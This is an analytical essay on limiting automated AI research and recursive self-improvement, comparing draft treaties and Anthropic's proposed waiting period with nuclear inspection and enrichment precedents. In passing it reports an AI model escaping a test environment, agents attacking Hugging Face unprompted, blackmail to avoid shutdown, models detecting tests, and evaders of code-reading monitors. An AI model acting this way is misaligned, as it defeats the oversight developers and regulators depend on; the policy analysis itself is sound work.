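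Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has suggested a test that a model fails only after it has done what the test is meant to prevent. He told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

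However, AI abilities usually improve over several models, so regulators could test each model and stop development at an early warning sign. They would need enough time between models to do this, and automated research would shorten that time. The claim that testing comes too late is therefore stronger if AI, rather than people, does most of the research.

There is good evidence that the leading companies are already pursuing AI self-improvement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers and finds that improving AI at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at these companies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 developers and company leaders signed a statement that they "could be close to automating AI research". Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts from independent experts that place this automation between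 2028 and 2033, and expect that it could then lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic said of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", as Stuff reported. But Anthropic chose to publish the coding figures while automating research is legal and attractive to investors, and a ban would give companies a reason to withhold such information. It is disputed whether inspectors could then find the activity without the companies' help.

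The most serious objection is that people might reach superintelligence without automating research. Human researchers have improved AI quickly on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut that number by a factor of about seven, and people invented it without AI assistants.

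The proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require no approval for runs below 10<sup>22</sup>. If training efficiency tripled each year, this hundredfold gap would close in a little over four years. A developer could then match a model trained today at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit with a run too small to need approval, even if no AI had helped with the research.

A ban on automated research alone would therefore resemble a treaty that restricted enrichment but ignored plutonium. Supporters can respond by narrowing the aim and arguing that a ban would slow AI to a pace set by people, which would give governments time to respond. That is a good reason for a ban, but it is different from preventing superintelligence. Or they can widen the ban to cover research that makes AI more capable, whether people or AI systems do it, as Scher and colleagues do.

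Even if all this is right, a ban on an activity works well only if people can recognise the activity. The consultants' "red light" depended on the fact that only the authority would have had a lawful reason to open a uranium mine. AI companies, by contrast, have many lawful reasons to use AI for programming. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* forecasts that self-improvement will arrive through many compounding gains in models, tools and the ways they work together, and reports no consensus on which signals should trigger a pause. Banning the activity allows governments to act earlier, but they would still have to define it.

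### What Article VIII would forbid

The most detailed proposal is Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it necessary because AI improves through better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so limiting only the size of training runs would still let AI improve through better algorithms. They also fear a sudden, unforeseen breakthrough and new kinds of AI that need far less computing power.

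The article covers "Restricted Research", which falls into four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many places so that it escapes monitoring or evades the limits on size;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

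The limits on chip research are meant to protect monitoring. New manufacturing methods could let someone make untracked chips, which is hard today because production is complex and concentrated in a few places. More efficient chips would use less electricity, making a secret data centre easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

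A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "Controlled" research and open it to the division for review. They would have to prevent "Banned" research completely, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. The text would leave it to the division to decide which work belongs in each class and to move the boundary as the technology changed, much as the consultants of 1946 expected their own line to shift.

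The article has a weakness as a model for banning automated research. It defines the forbidden work partly by whether it leads towards superintelligence, so the lack of a test for the end product is a problem here too. *Article VIII*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mostly avoids this problem. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop or use. This rule is easier to apply but much broader. It could restrict an engineer's work to make a chatbot cheaper to run, and it has no exemption for medical or other applications.

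The second weakness is that the draft treats automation mainly as a future danger, although a ban on the activity, like a ban on the end product, can come too late. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. They wrote that models as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer, so they could concentrate on monitoring the training of new models. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI help accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic makes that judgement out of date. If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors must also check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

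The precedents offered for banning research are partial, because they involve secrecy and voluntary restraint rather than a worldwide legal ban on a line of research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about weapons and fissile material secret from the moment someone created it, unless officials released it. The courts never settled whether this was constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants put research on atomic explosives on their dangerous list, but they wanted the international authority to carry it out, because they thought it was dangerous not to know what such weapons could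 do. The Research Controls division would review other people's work and do no AI research of its own.

### The calls of 2026 to limit self-improvement

Most of the public appeals of 2026 are less sweeping than Article VIII. On 14 September Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers, saying that the race towards more powerful AI was increasing "existential risks to every aspect of our lives" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). He asked the countries that host frontier companies to make them report serious incidents and examine their effects on human rights, and to verify what their AI can do (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). Brakel describes Türk as urging countries to press companies to limit the use of self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work to make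 it safe, which falls short of a treaty that forbids the activity.

Brakel's employer, the Future of Life Institute, makes the same demand. It also wants governments to invest in ways of verifying what AI hardware is doing, so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States. The institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) mentions its March 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause in giant AI experiments. That letter concerned the power of the models that companies were training, but the institute's target is now companies' use of AI to make the next model.

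AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, is more specific about who should set the limit. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The group wrote it with CeSIA and The Future Society, and 22 organisations had signed by 28 September, including the Future of Life Institute. The three groups object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts verify, and they want an authority to make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, even when those systems are used only internally. Covering internal use matters for automated research because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either.

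The Rome Declaration of 16 July has the narrowest wording. It came out of a conference of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration calls for measures to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" that people have no means to monitor and, if necessary, halt. This wording would not cover research that people still direct, or full automation that they can monitor and halt. It does ask for a treaty, but on the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems rather than on self-improvement (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

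### A ban, or a limit until it is safe

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them, and the treaty would not release it from that promise if bombs became safe. None of these proposals for AI research is permanent in that sense. Even Scher and colleagues would eventually lift their restrictions, though perhaps after decades. Their suggested conditions include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

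The proposals differ in practice in what stops in the meantime and who decides when it may resume. Under Article VIII, banned research stops everywhere and governments must agree to restart it. Under AI Safety Connect's proposal, companies could continue below the common threshold. Türk's request, as Brakel describes it, does not specify who would judge whether the safety research is complete. If the companies decided, the limit could become a formality, but requiring every government to agree could make it effectively a ban.

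"Safely" also needs a definition, and experts disagree about what would show that a self-improving system is safe. The Rome condition is easier to check, since an auditor could ask a company to stop an automated research run and see whether the run stops. But it is weaker, because a system that stops during a drill might still produce a dangerous successor or behave differently when nobody is testing it.

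If the limit is meant to last until researchers make self-improvement safe, a ban on all automated AI research would stop some of the work needed to lift it. Claude agents already did some of this research in Anthropic's experiment of April 2026. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the hard problems and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They call the plan to automate alignment research an "irresponsible gamble". But Article VIII targets research that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor, so it would allow some automated safety research if officials could distinguish it from the banned research.

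## The case for permitting the activity under inspection and slowing it

Governments never adopted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and settled for inspection under the NPT. People who prefer supervising automated AI research to banning it can therefore claim the nuclear precedent at least as fairly as supporters of a ban. In their view, governments slowed the spread of the bomb by inspecting the dangerous plants and making them hard to acquire. A similar policy for AI would let companies automate research under observation, at a limited pace.

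### What Article IV allows

Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, if it keeps its promises not to acquire or spread bombs. The article also commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge, and does not mention enrichment by name.

Iran and many developing countries argue that peaceful use covers the whole fuel cycle, while American officials have often denied that the treaty contains a right to enrich. Both sides can cite the negotiations of the 1960s. The negotiators left out wording Spain wanted that covered the entire technology of reactors and fuels. But William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment under safeguards would not violate the treaty.

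Few governments claim that safeguarded enrichment is illegal, so the dispute is mostly about what states owe one another. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that supports limits on weapons, opposes enrichment in Saudi Arabia but accepts that the treaty permits it. If Article IV gives states a full right to enrich, a state can treat a refusal to sell it centrifuges as a breach. If the treaty merely doesn't forbid enrichment, suppliers may refuse, or ask a state to give up enrichment in return for something else. The second reading fits the text better, and governments have built their other restrictions on it.

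### Restricting enrichment without a ban

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines discourage sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 2011 members have agreed to sell it only to states that have brought the Additional Protocol into force or, until they do, apply a suitable alternative such as a regional accounting system. The guidelines are not binding, and the group can make exceptions. In 2008 it exempted India, according to an account of American policy by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

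Before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to a country, its government must also sign a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2024), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list nine conditions for such an agreement, including permanent safeguards on whatever the United States supplies and American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses the material. But a partner could still buy enrichment technology elsewhere and use it on uranium from another supplier, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* points out.

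The "gold standard" closes this gap. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory. It also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before it could receive American exports. If it breaks the promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand its equipment and material back. A State Department spokesman coined the name for these terms in 2010, but the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand them of every partner. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a statement in the preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) attributes the retreat to the decline of the American nuclear industry and the unwillingness of some important states to accept more constraints.

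Governments have also tried to make national enrichment plants unnecessary. A country that depends on imported fuel may fear that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons. The IAEA therefore keeps a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A state whose safeguards record is in order can buy from the bank if its usual supply fails for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The IAEA's Board did not require customers to renounce enrichment, because many governments would have regarded that as an attack on Article IV.

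A multinational plant goes further and gives several countries a share in one facility. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco on this basis in 1970, so that no partner could divert its output without the others noticing. Shared ownership does not keep the technology secret, though. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. At France's Eurodif plant, foreign investors had a right to some of the enriched uranium but no access to the machinery. Iran bought a stake in the 1970s, fell out with France after its 1979 revolution and never received any uranium. Iranian officials still cite the episode as a reason to enrich at home.

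More than thirty countries generate nuclear power, and fewer than half of them enrich uranium. This is some evidence that restricting an activity without banning it can work, although many countries may have chosen not to enrich because buying fuel is cheaper.

### The Saudi agreement

The latest American agreement, signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, relaxes the restrictions. President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August, and it would run for 30 years. According to the Arms Control Association, it provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which the two governments could agree to enrich uranium in the kingdom to 5 percent. A second study could lead to enrichment to 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff learn how the machines work. Davenport (2026) writes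 in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. She also cites a press report that Saudi Arabia could enrich by itself or with another partner after ten years if the study's findings are unfavorable.

The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. A separate arrangement would let IAEA inspectors visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, at 24 hours' notice. It does not appear to let them visit undeclared sites, so much of the gap exposed in Iraq in 1991 would remain. That gap matters more because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

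Supporters of the agreement argue that if the United States doesn't sell Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, Russia or China will, with fewer safeguards. Analysts at the Washington think tank FDD (2026) fear that American sales would instead lead Russia and China to abandon their own restraint. So far neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with the technology, and Russia has a commercial reason not to, because it makes money selling fuel with its reactors. Other states may also want the new terms. The Emirates can ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets a better deal, and the United States is already discussing enrichment with South Korea, though without supplying the technology.

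The US-Saudi nuclear agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. On 1 December two Democratic senators said they expected a Senate vote within days, but *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) considered the resolution unlikely to succeed. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (AGSI, 2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force later in December. Trump has also said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

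### Pacing the frontier

AI already has a rough counterpart to the fuel bank. Customers can pay to use a model over the internet without getting the means to build one, much as a utility buys fuel without owning centrifuges. This arrangement draws the same complaint about dependence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that countries without their own computing power come to depend on a few foreign providers, and proposes an institution with some of the IAEA's functions to supervise wider access. But access rules don't restrain companies that can already build frontier models. In 2026 people inside those companies began to propose limits on themselves.

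On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They said the world lacked the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

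In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

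Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

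Anthropic took the first step alone by embedding outside evaluators, who work inside the company over a long period with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators station inside banks. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. This lets them see more than an auditor who tests a model just before release. Amodei promised that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

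The first major result of this access was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR could not have made the estimate without access, but outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic kept the most informative evidence secret, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's evaluators are also there only because the company invited them, whereas IAEA inspectors work under a treaty.

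### What a waiting period slows

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, the most original of the five, is a waiting period after a company finishes a new frontier model, during which nobody may use that model to make future ones more capable.

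Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary on the essay, adds that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and that the proposed law would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

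To see how much time the wait adds, suppose a company finishes model A, uses it to research improvements, and then spends 60 days training model B. The research would take 120 days with the previous model. Model A doubles the speed, so the research takes 60 days and the whole cycle takes 120.

A wait does not stop the research, because the staff carry on with the older model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days lengthens the cycle by

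*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the research is still unfinished when the wait ends. With *s* = 2, each day of waiting costs half a day.

| Waiting period | Research | Whole cycle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 120 days | |
| 14 days | 67 days | 127 days | 6 percent |
| 60 days | 90 days | 150 days | 25 percent |
| 90 days | 105 days | 165 days | 38 percent |
| New model never used for research | 120 days | 180 days | 50 percent |

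In this example, Anthropic's voluntary limit would delay each model by about a week, or by little more than two days if the new model made research only 20 percent faster. The company's other decision, to postpone the start of pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, probably slows it more. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training.

The wait would have its greatest effect on runaway self-improvement. If AI did all the research almost instantly and training took only ten days, a company with no required wait could build about 36 generations in a year, each with the help of the one before. A 14-day wait would reduce that to 15, a 60-day wait to five and a 90-day wait to three or four. During the wait, the company could train other models with help from older ones, but it could not use a new model to build its successor any sooner. Even if training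 took almost no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait only four. A 90-day wait would give people some time to examine each generation even in this extreme case, while two weeks might not be enough for a serious test.

The wait does not limit how much better each model is than the last. It also does not slow research by people, larger training runs, or work with models that have already completed the wait. A company might avoid it by releasing many small updates, none of them significantly more capable than the one before, or by using a half-trained version of a model before the wait begins. Officials would also have to decide whether the exemption for safety work covers research that has commercial uses too. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also turned language models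 into successful commercial chatbots.

### Too weak, self-serving, or a licence

Some critics think that companies will never restrain themselves enough. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September after working on pre-training there and at OpenAI, wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic's policy gives this view some support, since its wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. Reuters attributed the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he thinks the leading American laboratories are no more than a few months apart. When rivals are that close, a company can lose its lead through even a modest delay, so companies will probably keep their waits short unless a law binds them all.

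Others accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to get rules that favour it, as Amodei acknowledges. Its models compete with those it wants governments to regulate, and it went public in November. Amodei writes that coordination would allow developers to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which would appeal to one of the leading developers. He also admits that leading the field speeds up the whole field. However, Anthropic has delayed its own next model and paused the general release of new frontier models, both of which could lose it customers. The argument for a speed limit could be right despite Anthropic's interest, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to choose the number of days and decide which models count.

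Supporters of a ban object that inspecting a dangerous activity without prohibiting it gives it official approval. The consultants of 1946 made the same point about reactors. Under Anthropic's rule, an embedded evaluator who finds a model designing its successor on the fifteenth day has found no violation. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control of self-improvement to a system that is not clearly aligned.

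Under Amodei's framework, as Parekh summarizes it, government testers or licensed outsiders could block a company from training or releasing a model, and the law would set levels of ability that no model could pass without matching gains in safety. That amounts to a conditional prohibition, but it depends on tests that reveal the danger in time, and supporters of a ban doubt that such tests exist.

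Opponents of this approach can also draw on the nuclear record. The United States got the United Arab Emirates to renounce enrichment completely in 2009, had stopped insisting on such commitments by 2013, and in 2026 offered a neighbouring state a route to its own enrichment plant. Suppliers relaxed their restrictions when customers could threaten to go elsewhere, and a government that fears losing an AI race could shorten a waiting period for similar reasons.

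Those who favour supervision can reply that a ban needs more political will, and that governments that could not hold to the gold standard would be unlikely to enforce a stricter rule on themselves. Gomes also warns that restrictions without a legal alternative push activity out of sight. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up. He is writing about access to models and chips, not automated research, but a ban could similarly lead companies or governments to move the research into secret projects with no evaluators present.

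## The case that AI research leaves too little trace for the model to work

A ban could push automated AI research into secret projects, and so could a licensing system that some governments refused to adopt. Either policy works only if inspectors can detect hidden research. Critics of the nuclear model think they could not, because the IAEA searches for particular metals and AI research produces no comparable material.

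### What an inspector would have to find

Uranium has mass, leaves particles and cannot be copied. A better training algorithm may be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file intact, so the theft would never appear as a shortfall in an inventory.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six oversight systems on six criteria and gives IAEA safeguards the top mark for accountability, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. "AI capabilities have no equivalent," Rost writes, since a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb, but an evaluator may need to be as capable as the model to judge what it could do. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them, with up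 to 80 percent accuracy. The ratings are one analyst's judgement and concern what finished models can do, whereas inspectors enforcing a ban on automated research would have to recognise an activity while it is going on.

That activity can look like the maintenance that any large software company does. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible. In doing so, an AI was helping to develop AI. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from work like this, in which developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Probably no single change to a training program would be as incriminating as a particle of highly enriched uranium at a plant that declares none.

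The experiments can also be small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the improvements in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the number in one standard server, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster. The other half of the improvements needed more computing power, and many ideas that succeed in small trials fail at full scale, so a developer who wants to be sure must eventually run a larger and more visible test.

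Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option of a verified pause, admits that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Large training runs are the most conspicuous part of AI development, so the research that precedes them is even easier to conceal. Anthropic does not conclude that verification is impossible, and it mentions the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. But it adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI.

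The objection is much weaker inside a company that has admitted inspectors, because research there leaves code changes, experiment logs and bills. According to a chart that the software developer Willison (2026) discussed on his weblog, OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents per researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. An auditor with those accounts would have known that something had changed without reading any code. But the company holds the records, and they don't cover undeclared laboratories. The IAEA had the same problem with undeclared sites in Iraq before 1991.

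### Nuclear research that used no uranium

The IAEA has also had to deal with research that leaves no nuclear material to find. Engineers can calculate how a bomb would implode, use a harmless metal in place of uranium to test the explosives that squeeze its core, and spin empty centrifuges to see whether they hold together.

Governments disagree about what the IAEA may ask about such work. In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said that the agency had limited legal authority to investigate, "absent some nexus linking the activity to nuclear material". Some governments conclude that explosives research is outside the inspectors' authority. VCDNP (2019), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, rejects that reading. Under the 1972 terms the IAEA may request a special inspection whenever a state's information is not adequate for it to do its job, and signs of bomb design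 are a good reason to doubt that the state has declared all its uranium. According to VCDNP, the word "nexus" came from an internal discussion about getting the Board to agree to act, which would be easier the closer the link to nuclear material.

The limit is therefore more political than legal, but it still restrains inspectors. By 2019 the IAEA had formally demanded a special inspection of undeclared sites only once, in North Korea. Its Board called access "essential and urgent", but North Korea refused.

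Centrifuge work is somewhat easier to ask about because states must declare it under the Additional Protocol. But the protocol's equipment lists date from 1997, and by 2019 the IAEA Board had never updated them, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group was on the thirteenth version of its own list. An AI treaty whose definitions went that long without an update would be useless.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and banned some weapons research. Iran promised, among other things, not to develop or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for a ban on software research, and it was one of the weakest parts of the deal. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, pointed out in 2017 that the section containing the ban did not commit Iran to declare anything or give inspectors access. Russia disputed that the IAEA had any mandate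 to check whether Iran was complying with that section.

When inspectors did learn of such research, they usually started from people and documents. In September 1991 Iraqi guards trapped a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found documents on the bomb programme and would not hand them back. Iraq's crash programme of 1990, which would have used safeguarded reactor fuel, stayed hidden for four more years, even though inspectors could by then go almost anywhere. Iraq admitted it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. In 2003 British and American intelligence agencies, which had infiltrated A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be stopped.

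An exile group brought Iran's centrifuges to public attention in 2002 by revealing the plant at Natanz. Iran said it had developed the machines through simulations and tests that used no uranium. In 2003, swipe samples from a Tehran workshop contradicted this, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

Iran's work on bomb design was harder to establish. The IAEA's inquiry spread to military sites, and the agency set out its evidence in November 2011, according to The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*. Its final assessment, in December 2015, found coordinated weapons work before the end of 2003 and no credible sign of such work after 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. Iran continued to deny everything. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of the programme's papers from a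 Tehran warehouse. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019), the think tank that also criticised the Saudi agreement, accused the IAEA's leaders of hesitating to follow up such evidence for fear of damaging the 2015 deal. Inspectors did later visit undeclared sites in Iran, and swipe samples from three of them contained particles of processed uranium.

These cases show that informants and documents can expose research that leaves no material behind, but that it can take years. The IAEA published its evidence on Iran's design work eight years after the main effort ended, and its final assessment twelve years after. Governments could tolerate the delay because Iran still needed enriched uranium to build a bomb, and inspectors were counting what it had declared. Physical evidence also helped settle disputes that began with documents. An AI inspector who received a leaked memo could look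 for matching code and logs, but digital records are easier to destroy than traces of uranium in a building. A research result may also be useful at once to anyone with enough chips, so discovering the research several years late would do little good unless the chips were under control.

### Watching the researchers

Advocates of research limits accept much of this objection and propose to verify a ban mainly through people. They can point out that the IAEA has relied less on routine accounting since the early 1990s (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

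Under Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, every government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to restricted areas, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place permanent auditors in organisations that were once AI companies or whose work is hard to tell from restricted research. The version of the article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives these tasks to a new international agency, which would track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

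The plan depends on how many people an agency would have to watch. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge. An agency could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a precedent for helping such people as well as watching them. It kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

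Under Article X, governments would also offer informants and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop informants from speaking. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so any member could block an inspection of itself or an ally. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a similar right to short-notice inspections without requiring consensus, but no state has ever used it.

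In a 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 possible measures and judges that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best at exposing secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI that reads all the code and alerts human inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors would need to know that every piece of code went through the check and that nobody could fool the AI, and both would be hard to show. Scher also expects the law itself to deter much of the research. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

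Watching researchers becomes less useful as AI replaces them. A secret project that replaces 500 researchers with five researchers and thousands of AI agents cuts its possible informants from 500 to five. Scher acknowledges that once AI can do the research, a hidden project needs only compute, and he calls undiscovered data centres the most difficult challenge for any verification scheme. Monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees, but inspectors can monitor only the agents they know about. For the scheme to keep working once AI does the research, governments have to find the chips or keep models that can do research from spreading. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

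### How earlier limits on research fared

Cryptography is the closest precedent for restricting algorithms, and a discouraging one. From 1954 the United States classed encryption as a munition and controlled its export. In Britain the intelligence agency GCHQ had worked out by 1973 how two strangers could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. It kept the method secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and three other academics published a practical version in 1978. In the 1990s banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and the export controls became a burden on American companies. A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code was protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, because for years American companies had to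 sell weaker versions of their software abroad.

Before the first bomb existed, Leo Szilard urged other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, with limited or ambiguous success, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviews. American journals began withholding papers in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that they had stopped printing anything on the subject and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Soviet spies then obtained the plutonium design from inside the Manhattan Project. Another study in Hatz's review concludes that even security as strong as the Manhattan Project's would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader.

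Biologists have had more success with short pauses by small groups. In January 2012 the scientists studying how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals agreed to stop for 60 days, and they ended up waiting about a year. The US government paused funding for such research from 2014 to 2017.

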